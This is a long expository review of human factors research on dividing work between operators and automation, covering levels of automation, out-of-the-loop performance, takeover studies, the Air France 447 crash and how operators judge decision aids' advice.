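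Fitts came to agree with much of this. In 1962 he wrote that when engineers cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows how little psychologists understand about how people perform it. He also called his earlier attempt at a list a trap he had fallen into. De Winter and Dodou think the criticism does not apply to the 1951 list, because it credits people with abilities that nobody could then describe mechanically. Their reply is fair, but it gets weaker whenever engineers build one of those abilities into a machine. As de Winter and Dodou acknowledge, machine learning has already given computers a form of inductive reasoning. Jordan's contrast is also dated, since a system that learns from data may be more flexible and much less consistent than the machines of 1963.

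### Ten levels and four stages

In most real designs, a machine does part of a function, so a list that assigns each function wholly to the operator or the machine leaves these designs out. Fitts's report had sketched four roles for the operator, ranging from primary control with mechanical assistance to no role at all. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale of automation. The table paraphrases the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

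| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the operator decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
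| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator |

The largest step is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is busy with something else, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Lundberg and Johansson find it odd that, at the top of the scale, the machine reports less as it becomes more independent, until it reports nothing. How independently a machine acts and how much it reports are separate design choices. A machine could act entirely by itself and still report everything it did, but the scale has no place for such a machine above level 7.

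The ten levels also cover only decisions and actions, but a machine can help earlier, by gathering or interpreting information. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automation into four stages that roughly follow how people process information: acquiring it, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers set a level for each stage separately, predict how the design will affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and change the levels if the predicted effects are bad. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

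For example, an aid might support a controller who has to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. Two aircraft at the same altitude are converging and will pass within three miles of each other in eight minutes.

Suppose the designer chooses a high level of automation for the first stage, acquisition. The system collects positions, altitudes, speeds and flight plans, puts them on one screen and highlights aircraft flying at the same altitude. The controller no longer has to gather these facts from paper strips and radio calls, but she still has to notice when one is wrong, for instance when an aircraft has left its planned route to avoid a storm. If the system hid aircraft it classed as irrelevant, she would also have to decide when to distrust the filter.

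Analysis is also highly automated. The software projects every track forward, compares each pair of aircraft and displays a warning that gives the distance and the time remaining. With twenty aircraft in the sector there are 190 pairs, so this spares the controller much searching. Her remaining job is to judge whether the prediction will hold. It is based on both aircraft continuing as planned, but she may know that one pilot has just asked to descend.

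For the decision, the designer picks level 4, and the software suggests turning the eastbound aircraft ten degrees to the right so that it passes behind the other. The controller checks whether the turn would create a new conflict with a third aircraft, and has to devise a solution herself only if it would. At level 3 she would choose between several turns. At level 6 she might have thirty seconds to stop this one before the software carries it out.

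The last stage, action, stays almost entirely manual. The controller gives the instruction by radio and listens to the pilot read it back. At a higher level of automation, she would send the instruction by data link with one key press. That would save time on a busy frequency, but she would lose a chance to notice, as she speaks, that she is turning the wrong aircraft.

These settings are close to what Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for future air traffic control. They favoured high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the automation was reliable. For decisions, they would allow high levels only where the risk was low, and otherwise thought the computer should at most suggest a preferred option. They worried that a controller who no longer made the choices would lose track of the traffic, grow complacent and get out of practice.

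### The substitution objection

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, think that neither Fitts's list nor any refinement of it can help people and automation work together. Their argument, with steps filled in from related work, goes roughly like this:

1. Comparing people and machines can settle who should perform a function only if the rest of the work stays the same when a machine takes that function over.
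2. The rest of the work does not stay the same. Somebody has to set the machine up, watch it and interpret its output, and people adapt their skills and routines to it.
3. These changes are qualitative. The operator ends up with different work, and not simply with less of the old work.
4. The designer's comparison therefore measured strengths at a job that will no longer exist in that form.
5. So a list of relative strengths cannot settle the division.

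Critics call the assumption described in the first step the substitution myth. The conflict aid shows why they think it is dangerous. Before the aid arrived, the controller found conflicts by scanning the screen, which also taught her which pilots were slow to respond and where there was room to move an aircraft. The software is better at finding conflicts, but she needs what she learned from scanning to evaluate the turn it suggests. A designer who follows the list counts on her good judgement but gives the software a task on which that judgement depended.

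Hollnagel identifies three further assumptions behind function allocation. The first is that people and machines have essential capabilities, which a designer can use as building blocks. The second is that the boundary of the joint system stays the same however functions are allocated. Free flight is a counterexample if Hollnagel is right that it would move the boundary. The third is that the designer can specify in advance every function the work will require, which is plausible for a bottling line but much less so for an emergency.

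*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) distinguishes intrinsic capabilities, which are what a person or machine can do in general, from functional capabilities, which are what each can do in the circumstances of the moment. Fitts's list covers only intrinsic capabilities. The conflict software can always calculate faster than the controller, but she may be better at predicting where the aircraft will go when a line of storms has made half the flight plans out of date.

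The objection holds against using the list once, at the start of a project, and treating the result as final. Relative strengths still matter, because a designer needs to know what people do well to predict how they will cope with the changed work. The second step of the objection is also stronger in some cases than in others. Automatic printing of flight strips probably changes a controller's job very little, while automatic conflict resolution changes it a lot.

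Dekker and Woods would replace the question of "who does what" with Dekker's question of how people and machines get along. A designer who has answered that question still has to decide, for example, whether the air traffic controller or the software sends the instruction to the aircraft. De Winter and Dodou report a similar complaint from Lintern, that researchers who give up any concrete interest in function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously.

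### In defence of the list and the levels

De Winter and Dodou, unusually, defend the list as a scientific theory meant to explain which functions designers automate, not as a set of instructions. They then assess it by six criteria for theories in cognitive science: plausible assumptions, explanatory power, ease of understanding, simplicity, fit with the data, and extension to new cases.

Few methods of allocating functions are as simple as the list. De Winter and Dodou contrast it with a 2008 model that estimates a driver's workload from age, speed and road curvature, and uses the estimate to time in-car messages. The model is precise, but they doubt that its figures would hold outside the laboratory. They also find that the list fits practice in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly handle routine work and people diagnose, plan and decide. A 1997 review of practitioners'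 opinions found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

This argument defends the Fitts list better as science than as advice. Designers may have automated routine functions because those were the easiest to automate, in which case the leftover principle predicts the same pattern. Even if the list accurately describes what designers have done, that does not show they were right to do it. The plants whose automation problems Bainbridge described fit the list quite well. De Winter and Dodou accept that some of the eleven statements may no longer hold and that the list does not model the problems automation brings. Their historical point is stronger, since many critics have attacked a cruder position than the one in the 1951 report.

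The ten levels and four stages can be defended on different grounds, because Parasuraman and colleagues agree with much of the substitution objection. They write that automation changes human activity rather than merely supplanting it, and that this is why levels should be chosen carefully. Under their method, the designer has to predict how the rest of the work will change. Moving the conflict aid from level 4 to level 6 changes the controller's job, and two designers who disagree about the move can use the scale to specify exactly which change they mean.

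But the method depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with much of his criticism of the evidence for those predictions. They accept that models derived from human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this leaves a frustrating gap between what the models predict and what researchers see in practice. Like Kaber, they want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. The levels can still be useful for describing a design even if they turn out to predict its effects poorly.

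### Function congruence

Hollnagel's alternative is a form of the complementarity principle that he calls function congruence. The designer gives operator and machine overlapping functions so that they can redistribute the work as needs and capabilities change. Hollnagel starts from the goals of the joint system and the functions needed to reach them, and ends with a set of possible allocations instead of a single one.

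For the conflict aid, this would mean that the controller and the software can each detect conflicts and work out solutions. On a quiet night she might detect conflicts herself, with the software warning her only about any she missed. In the evening rush the software would detect conflicts and she would resolve them. If the radar data became unreliable, she would take over both functions and admit fewer aircraft to her sector. The designer has to make all three arrangements work, as well as the switches between them.

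Hollnagel wants several arrangements for who detects a problem and who corrects it, because each has a drawback. An operator who does both stays aware of the process but may become overloaded and cause delays. If the machine detects and the operator corrects, the work is less monotonous, but the operator may become less attentive. If the operator detects and the machine corrects, the corrections improve, but the operator may understand less of what is going on. A machine that does both works well in the conditions its designers planned for, but the operator loses understanding and skill.

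Human teams already share work in this way. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites field studies of healthcare, emergency management, transport control and military operations, in which team members step in and out of one another's roles as needed, sometimes without specific training. They can do this because they monitor their colleagues' work while doing their own. A colleague at the next desk can see that a controller is struggling, but conflict software would need another way to detect this, and someone would have to decide whether it may act on what it detects.

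Overlap is also expensive, because an employer has to train controllers in functions that the software usually performs and give them enough practice to stay good at them. When two parties can both do a job, each may leave it to the other. Hollnagel presents function congruence as a principle, with no trial to show that its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

Hollnagel's *A function-centred approach to joint driver-vehicle system design* (2006) argues that human-centred design is just as inadequate as machine-centred design, because it also sets one part of the system against the other. People drive to get through traffic safely, so he thinks design should help the driver and vehicle together stay in control of that task. A human-centred designer might start with what the driver needs from a warning display. A designer following Hollnagel would instead start with what it takes to keep a safe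 distance from the car ahead, then ask how the driver and car can do it together.

Hollnagel still compares people with machines. He tells designers to consider the relative strengths and limitations of the components, and in 2023 he summed these up by saying that humans are good at anticipatory control and automation is good at compensatory control, meaning the correction of deviations. This is a Fitts list with two entries, but he wants these strengths to inform a choice among arrangements that can change, whereas a literal reading of Fitts fixes one arrangement in advance.

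### Joint human–AI work

Recent frameworks for working with artificial intelligence (AI) keep more of the older schemes than their vocabulary suggests. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, says that designers of earlier computer systems divided the work in advance according to the strengths of people and machines. He thinks people and AI systems can divide it dynamically, again according to their strengths. Fitts's comparison remains, but it is now made repeatedly during the work.

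Wei Xu and the psychologist Zaifeng Gao have built this idea into a framework they call the human–AI joint cognitive system. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*. The framework treats the operator and the AI system as two cognitive agents within one unit of analysis, and applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to both. An interface lets each draw on the other's awareness of the situation, and the two share decisions and control.

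Gao's group designed a car display that shows the driver what the automated system has detected, how it interprets the scene and what it predicts will happen next. Drivers can then adjust how much they rely on the system as traffic conditions change. For an airliner with a single pilot, the group proposes dividing the work among the pilot, the onboard system and a ground support station, and moving functions among them during the flight. The pilot would keep final control.

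The framework describes people and AI as partners of equal cognitive standing, yet it gives people the leading role and the final decision. These positions need not conflict, since a junior doctor can contribute as much to a diagnosis as the consultant who signs it. Xu puts people in charge because of a concern he credits to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that talk of human–AI teams may lead developers to build systems over which people lose control. Lintern had the same fear about machine team-mates. Xu also concedes that current AI falls short of what an effective collaborator would need. But giving people the final decision does not ensure that they are able to make it. At level 6, a controller with thirty seconds to veto a turn formally has the final decision, but may spend most of that time finding the aircraft on the screen.

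In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) record separately who performs each activity in scientific research shared by people and AI systems, and who has the authority to make the decisions that matter. They draw on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, and on Shneiderman's argument that a high degree of automation can go with a high degree of human control, which a single scale from manual to automatic cannot represent. In AutoResearchClaw, for example, AI agents run a sequence of research steps, and a human researcher controls whether the work proceeds at set checkpoints. The distinction between performing an activity and having authority over it also matters among machines, since an AI agent acting as critic may find a flaw in a study but have no authority to stop it.

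Zheng and colleagues call an approval ceremonial unless the person giving it can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation. They add that whoever selects the options has influence even without formal authority. This influence is easy to miss at level 3 of the older scale. If the conflict aid narrows twelve turns to three, the controller can choose freely among those three but may never see the nine that the software discarded.

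Xu puts people at the centre of design, while Hollnagel says nobody should be there. They are mostly answering different questions, because Hollnagel is concerned with what a design should achieve and Xu with who has final authority. They would disagree about a case in which operator and machine together do better if the operator cannot intervene, such as an emergency manoeuvre that has to begin within a second. Hollnagel's approach favours letting the machine act. A designer who accepts Xu's rule could still allow this, but only if people use their authority beforehand to decide under which conditions the machine may act alone.

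Experiments have so far done little to decide between such positions. Gao and colleagues list how best to transfer control between people and AI as an unsolved problem. They also say there are too few long-term data to assess whether people who work with these systems lose skills or come to depend on them.

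## How operators lose track of what the machine is doing

A controller who spends most of her thirty-second veto period looking for the aircraft is out of the loop. Human factors researchers use this term for operators who no longer follow the process closely enough to take over promptly and correctly. Bainbridge reasoned through how automation would put people in this position. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested the idea in experiments, mostly with students but sometimes with licensed crews, and the results do not all agree.

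### From acting to watching

Suppose an airliner is cruising on autopilot while one engine slowly loses power. A pilot flying by hand would feel that something was wrong, because he would have to push harder and harder on the controls to keep the aircraft straight. When the autopilot makes those corrections for him, he feels nothing through the controls. The engine gauges still show the loss of power, but he has to look for it on displays that have looked normal for hours.

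When a pilot monitoring an autopilot does check the instruments, he only has to judge whether it is behaving acceptably, so he can stop thinking about the readings much sooner than a pilot who must work out what they mean to decide what to do next. Psychologists have also found that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they were given. The monitoring pilot's understanding of the flight therefore goes out of date without his noticing. When the autopilot can no longer compensate and disconnects, he takes over an aircraft that is already rolling to one side and has a few seconds to find the cause, choose a response and carry it out.

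*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 crew over the Pacific who did not know that an engine was failing because the autopilot was compensating for it. When the compensation ended, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

Each step can fail on its own. An operator may stop looking at the gauges because the work is monotonous or because he is complacent, meaning that he monitors the machine less closely than its actual reliability warrants. He may also look as often as he should but not think about what he reads. An alarm helps much more with the first problem than with the second. Kaber and Endsley point out that an operator with little to control may still have too many components to monitor.

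### Mode confusion

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode confusion in airline cockpits, in which the operator misjudges which mode the machine is in. An autopilot has many modes, which determine the targets it follows and how it responds to the pilot's instructions. A pilot who misjudges the mode may give an instruction that has an unintended effect or expect behaviour that does not occur.

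On one type of airliner, pilots used the same knob to set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed, depending on the mode. A crew wanting an angle of 3.3 degrees could descend at 3,300 feet per minute instead, roughly four times as fast as they intended. SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting company, lists the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible case of this error.

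A crew that makes this mistake isn't necessarily out of the loop in the usual sense. They have just given the autopilot an instruction and may be thinking hard about the descent, but they are wrong only about which rule the machine is applying. Sarter and Woods blamed the growing number of modes, and automation that changes mode without a pilot's command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude.

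*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) treats this as a matter of display design. It argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation works as designed but an unsafe event still follows. A clearer mode display might well have helped a crew that confused an angle with a speed, but not the pilot with the failing engine, whose autopilot was in the mode he expected and who needed to see how much it was compensating.

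### Two laboratory experiments

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the shift from active to passive thinking in an experiment published in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The experiment compared five levels of control by the system. At the lowest, participants decided alone. At the next three, the system recommended a choice, acted if they agreed, or acted unless they objected. At the highest, it decided by itself. The system then failed, and all the participants had to decide without it.

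After the automation failed, participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had made their own decisions throughout. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Participants with automation also had lower situation awareness, but only at the second of Endsley's three levels, understanding. They could still report the basic data, so inattention was a poor explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the move from active to passive processing was most likely responsible.

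A second experiment fits this account less well. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides a control task into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. It defines ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 article evidently describes the same experiment. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for boxes that reached the centre, and there were always more boxes than they could eliminate.

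Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times at random moments, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times to ask questions about awareness.

Under normal conditions, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with carrying out their choices. In one version of this help, called batch processing, students queued boxes for the computer to eliminate. Although this was among the best arrangements while the computer worked, it was among the worst when the computer failed. Students who had been queuing boxes took longer to regain control and then handled fewer boxes by hand, apparently because they were attending to boxes further down the queue. Students who had been choosing boxes one at a time recovered better.

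Performance was worse when the person and the computer worked out options jointly than when either did so alone. This counts against the view that a closer union of operator and machine helps in itself. However, one of the arrangements with joint planning was among the best when measured by the number of boxes that students let through.

The awareness results differ most from those of 1995. Again only understanding varied, but this time it was better when the computer made the selection or shared in it, even under full automation. Students understood the priorities of the task relatively well when the computer chose from options that both it and the student had produced, yet this arrangement was one of the two that led to the slowest recovery when the automation stopped. The experimenters measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so nobody can check what a student understood at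 the moment of failure.

Endsley has since suggested that automation can let operators give more attention to understanding the process, at least until they have other tasks to do. That may be right in general, but it cannot explain the difference between her two experiments, because neither included another task. Workload is a more plausible explanation. The boxes kept coming, and students who had to select as well as monitor may not have had time to understand what they saw.

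### The lumberjack effect

Experiments of this size cannot settle much individually, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, the American psychologist Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 defence of this work by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, sums up the result with the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails.

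Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much automation each had and by how well people did, counting conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

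| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The drop in awareness was barely statistically significant, and the drop in workload fell just short of significance. Five of the eleven experiments on awareness found a decline, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The team also counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of poor awareness, so awareness and performance are less independent in these figures than they appear in the table.

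The team also thought they had found a threshold between automation that analyses information and automation that selects a decision. A controller whose software warns of a conflict still has to devise a turn, so she looks at the surrounding traffic. If the software proposes the turn, she can skip that step. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of this threshold, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a return to manual control fell to −0.90.

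The second figure is large, but it appears to rest on only two of the six studies, because the others did not measure a return to manual control. The students with the coloured boxes also understood their task better when the computer helped to select, the opposite of what the threshold would suggest. The explanation is plausible, and designers who expect operators to take over have some reason to leave them part of the decision, but the meta-analysis does not support a more exact rule. The meta-analysis also questions whether a medium level of automation is always best, since every step up seemed to bring some added risk.

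### Tests in nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in 2018, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that the 18 experiments provide little evidence about complex work. Only four used participants who were not students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Another tested airline pilots but recorded only routine performance. The experiment with working air traffic controllers found no effect of automation on any of the six outcomes in the meta-analysis.

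Jamieson and Skraaning had their own evidence from realistic simulators of nuclear plants. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of their slides from the same year, reanalysed four earlier studies. In one, from 2009, automation brought a whole plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of what the plant was doing and found 17 probable cases. After experts had examined these cases, the two researchers concluded that the expected damage to performance was absent.

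In a 1998 study, the same researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by level of automation, based on the activity of controllers, protections and automatic programs. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. This is a problem for the theory as well as the study, because designers cannot apply a rule about more or less automation to a plant if nobody can say which arrangement is more automated.

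Two years later, Jamieson and Skraaning published the most direct test in full, as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out procedures in a simulator that reproduces the whole control room, and the share of each procedure that a computer system ran for them varied. Situation awareness rose as the system did more. Workload did not change, and neither did performance when a fault occurred.

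Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

1. The fault was in the plant, where a relief valve failed to close, while the procedure system went on working. A more capable assistant might be expected to help with such a fault.
2. The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant readings were. A crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
3. The operators' own ratings of how far they were out of the loop did get worse with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
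4. With only eight crews, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on performance.
5. Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare performance after a fault with.

The most damaging objections concern the study's size and its awareness measure. A study of eight crews is too small to show that automation has no effect on how crews handle faults, and the awareness result is hard to interpret if the measure partly captured crews' general knowledge of the plant. Endsley, who agreed with Wickens on most points, added that the later faults would hardly have surprised the crews, because every scenario involved a valve that stayed open.

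Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly without giving reasons. They use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. The definition matters in practice because an operator may have to step in when the automation is working as designed but a sensor, a valve or a designer's assumption is at fault.

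Other studies of process control have produced results closer to the lumberjack effect. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, had participants run a simulated chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory. The researchers recorded how long the process stayed outside its limits and how often it shut down for safety. Full automation kept the plant within limits best under normal conditions, but awareness and performance were poorer when something failed. Performance under manual control was steadier during failures. The simulation was deliberately simple, and the participants in the first round were psychology students with little training, so Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint applies here too.

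Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that a high level of automation gave good performance and lower workload, but also lower situation awareness. Performance also held up in the Norwegian simulator, but the two studies disagree about awareness. The effect on licensed crews is therefore uncertain, though these studies give no good reason to think that professionals are immune.

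### Taking back a car

Drivers of partly automated cars have much less time to prepare for a takeover. In conditional automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, reports a study presented in 2017 that tested 20 drivers in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. While the car drove, the participants answered trivia questions on a tablet and were promised a 15-dollar bonus for a good score.

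Each participant made two half-hour drives. In one, the car handled most difficulties by itself, including roadworks, missing lane markings and a sharp curve. In the other, it gave the driver ten seconds' notice to take over before each of these, and five seconds' notice before reaching a slow vehicle ahead. The researchers measured steering, lane position and where the driver was looking in five-second segments after each takeover. Driving returned to normal 15 to 25 seconds after drivers had physically taken control.

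"Takeover time" can therefore mean very different things. The table shows this study's result next to earlier ones that Schwarz and colleagues review.

| What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|
| Response to an urgent request on a test track, with a hazard ahead | 2.1 seconds |
| The same, without a hazard | 2.3 seconds |
| Response to a request in stages, with a countdown | 17 seconds |
| Regaining control after a high level of automation | about 15 seconds |
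| Steadying the car completely | up to 40 seconds |
| From physical takeover to normal driving, in the Iowa simulator | 15 to 25 seconds |

Suppose a car warns its driver ten seconds before it reaches roadworks, and he takes the wheel three seconds later. He reaches the roadworks seven seconds after that, and on the Iowa figures he needs at least eight more seconds before he is driving normally again. A manufacturer that measured only the first three seconds would count this as a success. Another simulator study in the review compared warnings five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds with either warning, but those with the shorter one braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

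The simulated car always prompted drivers to take over, so these takeovers happened under fairly good conditions. If a car misses a hazard and gives no prompt, the driver has to notice the hazard before taking over. The study was also small, and it cannot separate the time drivers needed to understand the traffic from the time they needed to get used to the steering again. These limitations are reasons to distrust any single figure for how long a takeover lasts, but not reasons to expect that two seconds is enough.

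### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the captain had left the cockpit to rest and two co-pilots were at the controls when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

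The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning sounded at one point for 54 seconds without a break. The BEA found that the crew never recognised the stall and so never made the control inputs that would have ended it.

The co-pilots noticed within seconds that the autopilot was off and the speed readings were gone, and one of them called out the new control mode, but they did not put these facts together. This looks like the pattern Endsley and Kiris found in 1995, in which people still took in basic data but understood it less well. Mode confusion may also have contributed if the pilot flying still counted on stall protection, but nobody can know what he believed.

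The accident is not enough to establish that watching an autopilot caused the failure to understand, because there was no crew flying the same aircraft by hand in the same conditions for comparison. The BEA examined 13 earlier incidents in which airliners had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control of their aircraft, so an abrupt handover is not enough on its own to cause a crash. The investigators also pointed to surprise, a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, and guidance on the pilots' displays that may have encouraged them to keep the nose up. Each of these could have led a crew that had been following the flight closely to respond in much the same way during those four minutes.

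### Is situation awareness a real thing?

Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that concepts such as complacency, their main example, explain nothing. They called these concepts folk models, meaning everyday ideas about the mind presented as science. Dekker and his co-authors made the same charge against situation awareness, and it would apply to the statement that the crew of flight 447 lost situation awareness. According to them, a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a problem down into parts that researchers can measure. They also argued that a folk model is hard to test in a way that could prove it wrong, and that people soon apply it to situations it was never meant for. They proposed studying what people observably do and relying less on inferred states of mind.

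Their first complaint applies to much discussion of accidents. The BEA established that the crew did not understand that the aircraft had stalled. Saying that they had lost situation awareness repeats this finding and does not identify anything an engineer or instructor could change.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, citing a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance because they can compare what an operator believes with what is actually happening. If a pilot is asked whether the aircraft is descending, his answer is right or wrong regardless of what he does next. The distinction also helps identify the remedy, since a pilot who does not know he is descending needs a better display, while one who knows but moves the controls the wrong way needs training.

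The experiments mostly support the claim that situation awareness is a testable concept. Endsley expected automation to reduce understanding, but her 1999 data showed the opposite. Because data can contradict its predictions, the concept is more than a folk model. The dispute over the nuclear simulator is less reassuring. When Jamieson and Skraaning reported that awareness had risen, their critics replied that they had used the wrong measure. The critics had good reasons, but if researchers can choose the measure after seeing the result, Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint starts to apply again. Agreeing on a measure before the experiment would help more than further debate over definitions.

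In 2006, Neville Stanton and his colleagues in Britain proposed a third position, distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole joint system. No single member of a team needs all the information, as long as the right piece reaches the right person or device when it is needed. Endsley objects that a display holds data but is not aware of anything, which partly reopens the dispute over whether thinking extends beyond the head.

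The wider view, which follows information through the cockpit, does direct attention to different facts. On flight 447, the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the aircraft's computers then treated the readings behind the warning as invalid. The warning was therefore silent while the pilot was doing the wrong thing. When he briefly lowered the nose, which was correct, the measured speed recovered and the warning started again. A questionnaire about his awareness, had it been possible to give him one, would have recorded only that he was confused.

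Taking a wider view of the system has drawbacks. Andersson, in research at Chalmers University in Sweden, traced the out-of-the-loop problem in the turbine operation of a nuclear plant to factors at four levels of organisation. All of them may matter, but a designer can change only some. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, notes that the idea of automation failure has limits as the system boundary expands.

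## How operators judge a machine's advice

A decision aid can fail while still producing answers. The wrong answers look much like the right ones, and the operator has to decide which to act on. When an autopilot disconnects, by contrast, the crew at least know that it has stopped flying the aircraft.

Woods examined this job in his 1985 article through an imaginary computer consultant, a program that gathers data through its user and then issues a solution. He assumed that the solutions were usually correct, because that was how developers judged such programs. He still found three faults: the machine controls the exchange, the user has responsibility without usable authority, and nothing helps the user filter out wrong answers.

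### Three faults in a machine expert

When a doctor consults the program about a patient with a fever, the program determines which questions she answers and when it has enough data. If she thinks a recent trip abroad matters but the program has no question about travel, she cannot enter it. Woods quoted two designers who suggested winning doctors' acceptance by letting them enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought that users who reject a machine's solutions are very often reacting to a real defect in how the work is set up, such as the machine's control of the exchange.

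The doctor also answers for the outcome, so if she overrules the program and turns out to be wrong, she has to explain why she ignored it. If the consequences for her are serious enough, she may never overrule it, or she may find grounds for calling it unreliable and reject all its advice. Woods called this a double bind, and cited reports of it with simpler decision aids and in an automated steel mill. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist generally hands over both authority and responsibility, but when the program takes over the problem-solving, she is still responsible for the outcome.

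The operator could add most by filtering the program's answers, since the program is usually right and she is there to catch its errors. Woods pointed out that very little was known about how well people do this. An operator might notice that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember that the program tends to go wrong in similar situations. Both require expertise, which she may lose if the program does the diagnosing. She could instead solve each problem herself and compare answers, but then the program saves her no work.

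The form of the output can make filtering harder. Such programs often listed several diagnoses with a likelihood for each, and the doctor had to decide whether to act on the most likely one or on one that was less likely but more dangerous to miss. Woods added that the numbers looked like measurements but usually gave only a ranking, so a diagnosis scored at 80 was not necessarily twice as likely as one scored at 40.

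Explanations might have helped, but commercial developers had reasons to withhold them. Some told Woods they worried that a series of explanations would reveal enough of the program's rules to help a competitor. Others feared that good explanations would make employees more skilled, and that they would then leave and compete with the company.

### Output as evidence

Woods wanted the user to stay in charge of the problem and treat the machine's output as evidence to weigh against everything else she knows, rather than as a finished solution she can only accept or reject. For example, a program might remind a doctor that the drug she is considering can damage the kidneys and that the patient's last kidney test is three days old. Woods described two ways to provide such evidence: a program could criticise the user's own plan, or a graphic display could show the state of the problem so that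 she sees for herself what matters.

He drew support from research by Alty and Coombs on university advisory services for computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought about them and gave a solution with little explanation, much as the imaginary program does. This usually solved some problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, the two shared control and worked out what the problem was together, using the user's knowledge of her subject and the adviser's knowledge of the computer.

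In these studies, people advised other people, so the results make the proposal plausible but don't show that operators filter better when a machine offers evidence. To study the filtering, researchers need a way to measure it.

### A model of the filter

Woods and the psychologist Robert Sorkin modelled the operator and the machine as two decision makers in series. The machine examines every case first and flags those it classifies as faults. The operator then examines each flagged case and accepts or rejects the flag.

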